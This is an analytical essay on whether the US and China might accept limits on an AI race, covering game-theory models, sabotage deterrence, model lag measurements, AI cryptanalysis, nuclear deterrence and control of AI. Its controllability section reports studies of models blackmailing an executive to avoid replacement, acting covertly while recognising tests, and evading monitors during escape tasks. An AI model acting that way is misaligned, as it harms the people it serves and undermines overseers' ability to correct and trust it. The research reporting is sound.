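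In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rival companies that can adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of it. The companies race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the leader slows down or stops until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can sustain itself, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think these results might also apply to the United States and China.

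In the model, faster safety research makes restraint more likely but never rules out a race. Secrecy makes restraint harder, which is a serious problem for defence programmes. If a company can hide its newest AI for a while before using it, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more attractive.

Other recent work also finds room for restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) goes further and argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. The models support restraint only for governments that think the danger is large enough and can see what their rival is doing. They also treat each country as a single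 rational player, but Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years and may have short-term reasons to race even if the country would be better off with a pause.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Governments might also hold each other back without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to gain a strategic monopoly through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might first secretly corrupt a training run and, if that failed, turn to open cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation. To make it safer, they suggest that governments agree on the steps of escalation, build data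 centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

The threat of sabotage could change the mind of the confident leader in the illustrative model. If the threat cut the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 60 percent and raised its chance of losing to 30 percent, racing would yield 45 instead of 65. The leader would then accept a limit if c was below 0.25. It would still believe that AI is decisive, but it could no longer expect to finish the race undisturbed.

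But the threat has to be credible, and the rival has to know what would trigger it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that AI projects under such a system would need security strong enough to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing the AI, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage it. A government that improved its security for good reasons could undermine the deterrent.

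*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds it weakest on what should trigger a response. Hendrycks has suggested that states should respond when a rival has thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. He expects the resulting surge in progress to take months, which would leave time to act. *Refining MAIM* objects that the surge might be much faster, and that companies hand over research to AI gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a rival reaches that point. A general model can also become dangerous through improvements made after training.

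A foreign government would find all this even harder to judge. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that Hendrycks and colleagues underestimate this difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but as the MIRI essay points out, a state could not make that threat convincingly unless it already had some way to detect violations.

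Sabotage may also only delay a project, because developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to the MIRI essay. Its author has also seen several exercises in which teams playing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI. The attacks slowed both sides but never stopped them. This is weak evidence, since the exercises were few and the players were not governments, but Wildeford is similarly sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

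If sabotage only delays a rival, a government may have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. This threat would be more frightening but less credible, because carrying it out could start a war between nuclear powers. A leader who believed that AI would bring permanent security might accept the risk.

Supporters of MAIM reply that its critics blame it for dangers that would exist anyway. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that the attempt to build superintelligence gives states a reason to fight whether or not anyone adopts a deterrence policy. This is a fair point, since a state whose survival was threatened by a rival's AI would consider sabotage without needing a theory to justify it. But it only explains why attacks might happen. MAIM has the harder task of making the threat of attack reliable enough that no state needs to carry it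 out.

The MIRI essay suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals can see these more easily, and attacking a chip factory could set a programme back further than corrupting a training run would. But most advanced chips now serve civilian customers. A state that adopted this policy would threaten its rival's ordinary computer industry, and would have to accept similar threats against its own.

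## Evidence that could change the belief

To believe that AI may be decisive, a government has to think that one side can get far ahead, that its lead would become military power, that this power could overcome a nuclear deterrent, and that the AI would obey its owner. There is evidence on all four points, but much of it measures something slightly different from what a government needs to know.

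### The length of a lead

If rivals keep catching up within months, nobody is likely to hold a lead long enough to exploit it. A decisive lead would be more plausible if the gap grew from one measurement to the next while AI improved faster.

Researchers usually measure how far one AI developer lags another by taking the follower's best score and finding when the leader first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On 3 December the best of them was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index combining many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Since Kimi is Chinese, China's best public model is at most about three months behind the American ones on this index.

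These lags depend on when they are measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. The lags also describe the past, and nobody knows how long a Chinese developer will need to match Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model on 3 December, which scored 368.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, in which case the private tests are the better guide.

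The gap between open-weight and closed models in hacking skills is probably more relevant to armed forces. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had open-weight models attempt 70 short tasks and attack several simulated networks. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best one, China's GLM-5.2, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the networks. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. CAISI, its American counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work, but rated it well below the strongest closed American models.

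In October, the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months for a newer version of the same model. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, also includes a general estimate from May.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
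| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

The October figure may mean the cyber gap has widened again. Two closed models released in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen, and it warned that open-weight models might not repeat them. But Epoch AI used a different test, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

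#### Copying and hidden models

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, helps followers keep up. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training a small Meta model on the answers of a much larger OpenAI model, and the small model then followed instructions about as well as the larger one. That figure excludes what Meta had already spent on the small model, so distillation is a cheap way to improve a good model but doesn't make it cheap to create one.

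Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, considers distillation a major reason the American lead has shrunk. He cites a popular ranking on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. The ranking reflects which answers people prefer, which is a poor guide to military value. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place staff inside AI companies and to use breakthrough models before the public can. Doing so would be a sign that the Pentagon had come to care about having a model first.

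A rival can distil only a model it can question, so a developer that keeps its best model private protects its lead but also hides it. Raschka compares models' scores and notes that companies may have reached those scores earlier with private models. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how far ahead of public models the unreleased models were.

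Hidden leads can be short, though. Pruet and colleagues give the example of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years. Academics in the United States discovered it independently in the 1970s. Two AI companies also made similar kinds of discovery within months of each other, which suggests that neither was far ahead, but this is weak evidence about China.

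#### Computing power

China is much further behind in data centres than in models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, an Epoch AI study, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on the roofs of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They used the count to estimate how much electricity the computers could use, and Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimate that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. It is one of the largest in China, but has only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest American data centre. They expect the Huawei site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

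Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments track how much AI work a whole country can sustain and how quickly it could turn its computers to a national purpose. Avdeev (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a report for a Russian trade site, cites an estimate that Chinese users will rent foreign computing power equal to a million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These rented chips would count towards the first measure but probably not the second, because their owners could cut off access in an emergency.

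The next year or so should test whether a lead in AI can last. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, describes how Washington and the American AI companies moved in November against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once, and depicts the American lead growing to nine months. If Chinese models fall steadily further behind, chips matter as much as supporters of export controls believe, and a lead may be easier to keep than it has seemed. If Chinese models stay three months behind despite these limits, a lasting lead will be much less plausible.

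### Turning ability into military power

Cryptography is a good early test of whether AI ability becomes power, because a model can attack a code without factories or soldiers. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a serious flaw in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. The model took 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, to find a flaw in a scheme that experts had reviewed for two years. The discovery effectively halved the key's strength. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so cutting a key from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make the attack about 18 billion billion times easier. But nobody was using HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

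On 30 November, after two weeks of rumours that AI had broken the world's encryption, Anthropic published four more papers. One described how a future quantum computer could attack two newer standards. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the other three supported the security of such systems, and that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

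The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed five days later matter more, because they affect cryptography already in use. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications, had already called for a faster move. It warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

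A state that could read its rival's secret messages would gain a great deal. American codebreakers helped Hughes negotiate a better battleship ratio in 1922, and British codebreakers read much of Germany's military traffic in the Second World War. Neither success made the other side submit, and the war with Germany took years to win. The victim can also change its codes once it suspects a problem. The power gained from breaking a code therefore depends on how quickly armed forces can replace old equipment, some of which stays in service for decades.

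#### Hacking

AISI's longest published test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 matched a leading American model up to step 11 and then stalled. A full attempt cost about $46. The networks had no human defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so success would not show that AI could break into a well-guarded military system. A trial against a live defence team, on a copy of a real command network, would be much better evidence. Armed forces may already run such trials, but would be unlikely to publish the results.

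Cheap cyberattacks may also be too widely available to give any one state a decisive advantage. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. This worked for six releases and cost about $1,000 each time. In June the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that nobody can now keep these abilities from hostile users. That would count against the belief that one government could keep the best hacking abilities to itself.

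#### Recent wars

AI has made some military tasks far more efficient. Kateryna Bondar reported in a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the hit rate of small Ukrainian drones rose from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent when software steered them on the final approach. In a 2024 Georgetown University study, Emelia Probasco described how an American army corps using the Maven system needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The American figures come from exercises, and Ukrainian developers have an interest in reporting high hit rates.

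Even if both are accurate, they describe an important advantage, but not a decisive one. Drones that hit their targets several times as often did not produce a breakthrough in Ukraine in 2025, partly because Russia was improving its own drones. A war in which the side with better AI quickly defeated an opponent of similar strength would be strong evidence that better AI can be decisive, but no such war has happened so far.

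The change might come abruptly. Pruet and colleagues point out that many operations contain traps, moves that look good until one thinks far enough ahead. If one side's AI could reliably plan past that point and its rival's could not, a small difference in planning ability would give that side new options. Developers could get some warning by measuring how far ahead their systems plan under realistic conditions.

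### The survival of nuclear deterrents

Evidence that AI could find nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons would support the belief that AI is decisive more strongly than any test score would. Most of the good evidence is secret, including the findings of the US Navy's decades-long programme to look for ways to detect its own missile submarines.

Published studies of submarine detection disagree mainly about the future. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), researchers at the Australian National University combined expert judgements of many technologies into a forecast that submarines would probably become detectable by the 2050s, even if navies developed countermeasures. Pruet and colleagues describe one way this could happen. AI is helping in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, and these materials could make it practical to build a very sensitive detector of the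 magnetic disturbance around a steel hull. They add that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

The physics shows why sensitivity alone may not be enough. The disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance:

signal ∝ 1 ÷ distance³

A detector a thousand times as sensitive could therefore work at only ten times the distance. Suppose a submarine patrols four million square kilometres of ocean. A sensor with a range of one kilometre covers about three square kilometres, so watching the whole area would take about 1.3 million sensors. A range of ten kilometres would cut this to about 13,000, which a rich state might afford. But natural changes in the Earth's magnetic field already drown out faint signals, and a better sensor picks up more of this noise too. AI would have to separate the submarine's signal from the noise. A government could test this at sea by trying to follow its own submarines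 for months without losing them.

Mobile missiles on land may be easier to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile launchers without one confirmed kill. Pilots saw 42 missile launches but located the launcher well enough to attack in only eight cases. In June 2025, with control of the air and far better sensors, Israel said it destroyed more than half of Iran's launchers in twelve days. Iran still fired about 550 ballistic missiles. Israel's defences stopped most of them, but a few dozen landed in populated areas, which would have been a catastrophe if they had carried nuclear warheads. China and Russia are also much larger than Iran and have stronger air defences.

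Missile defence looks even less promising against a major power. In 2025 a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that the United States would need about 16,000 interceptors in orbit to try to stop ten North Korean missiles launched together. It would need so many because most would be on the wrong side of the Earth at any moment. AI would not change that, though it might improve the interceptors' guidance or make them cheaper to build.

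None of this suggests that a secure second strike is in danger now, but beliefs about it may change before the facts do. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that a government could attack because it feared its rival was close to being able to launch a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically infeasible. A government with a survivable deterrent therefore needs to convince itself, and perhaps its rival, that the deterrent will stay survivable.

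### The danger to whoever builds it

A government that doubts it could control advanced AI has a reason to accept a limit even if it expects to win a race. Evidence for or against that doubt would come from how models behave when misbehaving would help them, particularly when they detect no monitoring.

In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. The result shows that models from rival companies could act against the people they worked for without anyone telling them to. It doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other options.

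Later that year OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained the o3 model not to act covertly, for example by lying or hiding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model also became better at recognising tests, which explained part of the improvement. A defence ministry with similar results would not know how much safer its model had become.

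Monitoring could make up for this uncertainty if it worked well. Many monitors rely on visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working through a problem. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and can better control what it reveals when asked to. Recent models told to escape from weakly protected test environments also evaded a monitor more often when it had access only to their actions. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

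These are signs of a growing problem, but they don't measure the likelihood or severity of a catastrophe, and the payoff model depends on both. A serious incident inside a defence programme might persuade its own government quickly. Progress in safety research would make a race less frightening, but it would also make it easier to promise that a pause would be short.

### How evidence reaches decision-makers

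Heads of government don't read benchmark results. They hear about them from advisers, companies and intelligence services, or from a crisis.

Expert reviews have both lowered and raised governments' estimates of a weapon's value. The scientists who advised Nixon in 1969 helped persuade the government that germ weapons were worth little. In July 1941, a secret British review by the MAUD Committee found that a uranium bomb was practicable and "likely to lead to decisive results in the war". President Roosevelt heard the findings on 9 October and approved a much larger American effort. The committee made a strong case because it estimated how much uranium a bomb would need and how big the explosion would be. No public review of AI comes close to being that detailed, because nobody can specify the weapon.

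War games let officials experience a decision before they face it. In *Intelligence Rising*, an exercise about the future of AI, players represent governments and AI companies that choose what to research and whether to cooperate. In 2024, four researchers, including people who had run the exercise, reviewed 43 games. Races were common and destabilising, and players often launched cyberattacks on each other's AI projects. They also made international agreements, but these frequently came under strain. The review relied on what the organisers noticed and remembered, and they had also written the rules, so it is better evidence of how people reason about a race than of how a race would go.

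In a larger experiment relevant to the second strike, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players manage a crisis between nuclear powers. They varied whether a team had a secret way to hack its rival's nuclear command system and whether it knew that its own system was vulnerable. Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons, though some handed more control to subordinates or machines. Teams with the hack were often overconfident and attacked the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively.

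Sarah Kreps thinks that the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed makes developers cut corners on safety. The experiment gives another reason to doubt Kreps's argument, because players took the most dangerous actions when they felt sure of an advantage. However, they weren't facing real nuclear war, and a hack is much simpler to understand than AGI.

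Incidents get more attention than either reviews or games. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American official that his country would never again be in such a weak position, and it went on to build hundreds of new missiles.

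Shared assessments might help rivals draw the same lesson from the same facts. Allies already produce them, such as the joint cyber warning of June 2026. The nearest example among rivals is the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, whose advisory panel was nominated by about 30 countries, including the United States and China. But it deals mostly with risks to the public, not with the military balance. Scientists from both countries could fairly safely run the same tests for dangerous behaviour. Joint studies of submarine detection would be far harder, because each side would learn how to find the other's submarines.

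### Why a demonstration may raise fear and appetite together

A striking demonstration of AI's power shows states that AI is dangerous and also that it is worth having. The bombing of Hiroshima showed Stalin the same about the atomic bomb, and he ordered a crash programme to build one that same month.

The cryptography disclosures of December 2026 had a milder version of this effect. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts how a week of conflicting warnings sent cryptocurrency prices down sharply and officials had to assure people that their bank accounts were safe. Responding for the government, Clayton called on AI companies to act responsibly but also promised to ensure American leadership in the technology. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened security around their strongest models but also argued that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer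 Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Nobody in the exchange suggested that training such models should stop.

How a government reacts to a demonstration of AI's power may depend on whose demonstration it is, because hope of victory and fear of defeat affect its choice differently. If its own companies use AI to break a code, the government mostly learns what it could gain, while its rival learns what it could lose. The rival may then want a limit but have little to offer in exchange. Evidence that makes both sides feel vulnerable, such as the theft of the leading country's best model or an AI that disobeyed its owner, would probably do more to bring about an agreement.

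### Secrecy and interested sources

Secrecy weakens the evidence available even to experts. On 2 December the NSA listed the kinds of cryptography that operators of national security systems should look for and replace. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, reports that Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer he trusts, took the list as a sign that a widely used family of codes was probably broken or badly weakened. Hurst was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already favoured the alternatives, and he thought the public wording was not enough to tell. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, found that officials denied any immediate threat, while researchers expected the attacks to improve. Analysts in Beijing presumably had the same documents and found them just as hard to interpret, but had more reason to assume the worst.

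An interested source weakens evidence because its claims are predictable. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI is decisive. A company that sells AI would say so with 90 percent probability if it were true and 80 percent if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the official's belief after hearing the company should be:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33

The company's statement has hardly changed the belief. If an independent laboratory would make the same claim only 20 percent of the time when the claim was false, its report should raise the belief to about 66 percent. A denial from the company that AI was decisive would be more informative than its statement, and should lower the belief to about 18 percent.

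The discoveries in cryptography are more persuasive than most claims by AI companies because other people can check some of them. Anyone can study the published attacks, and the government has seen the secret ones. A rival government can study only the published attacks and can dismiss the rest as advertising or a bluff. Independent tests with published methods, such as AISI's, avoid part of this problem, but they mostly cover models that the public can already use. Outsiders know least about the models that would matter most to a belief about decisive AI.

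The readings below are those available in early December 2026.

| Belief | Test | Present reading | Effect on willingness to accept a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side can get far ahead | Does the follower's lag grow over successive measurements? | About 3 months in general ability and 6 to 7 in cyber skills, for public models | A short lag makes victory less certain and a limit more attractive |
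| A lead will last | Do Chinese models keep up after losing access to American chips and models? | Too early to tell | A lasting lead makes the leader less willing, unless the limit preserves it |
| AI ability becomes military power | Can AI beat live defenders, or quickly win a war between equals? | Strong results in mathematics and undefended networks, and an edge in war | Success would make the leader keener to race and its rival keener on a limit |
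| AI can defeat a second strike | Can a state track nearly all missile submarines and mobile launchers for months? | No public evidence that any state can | Secure deterrents lower the stakes, which makes a limit easier to accept |
| The owner would stay in control | Do models behave well when they think nobody is watching? | Misbehaviour in contrived tests, and monitoring is getting harder | Greater danger makes a limit more attractive if the rival will comply too |
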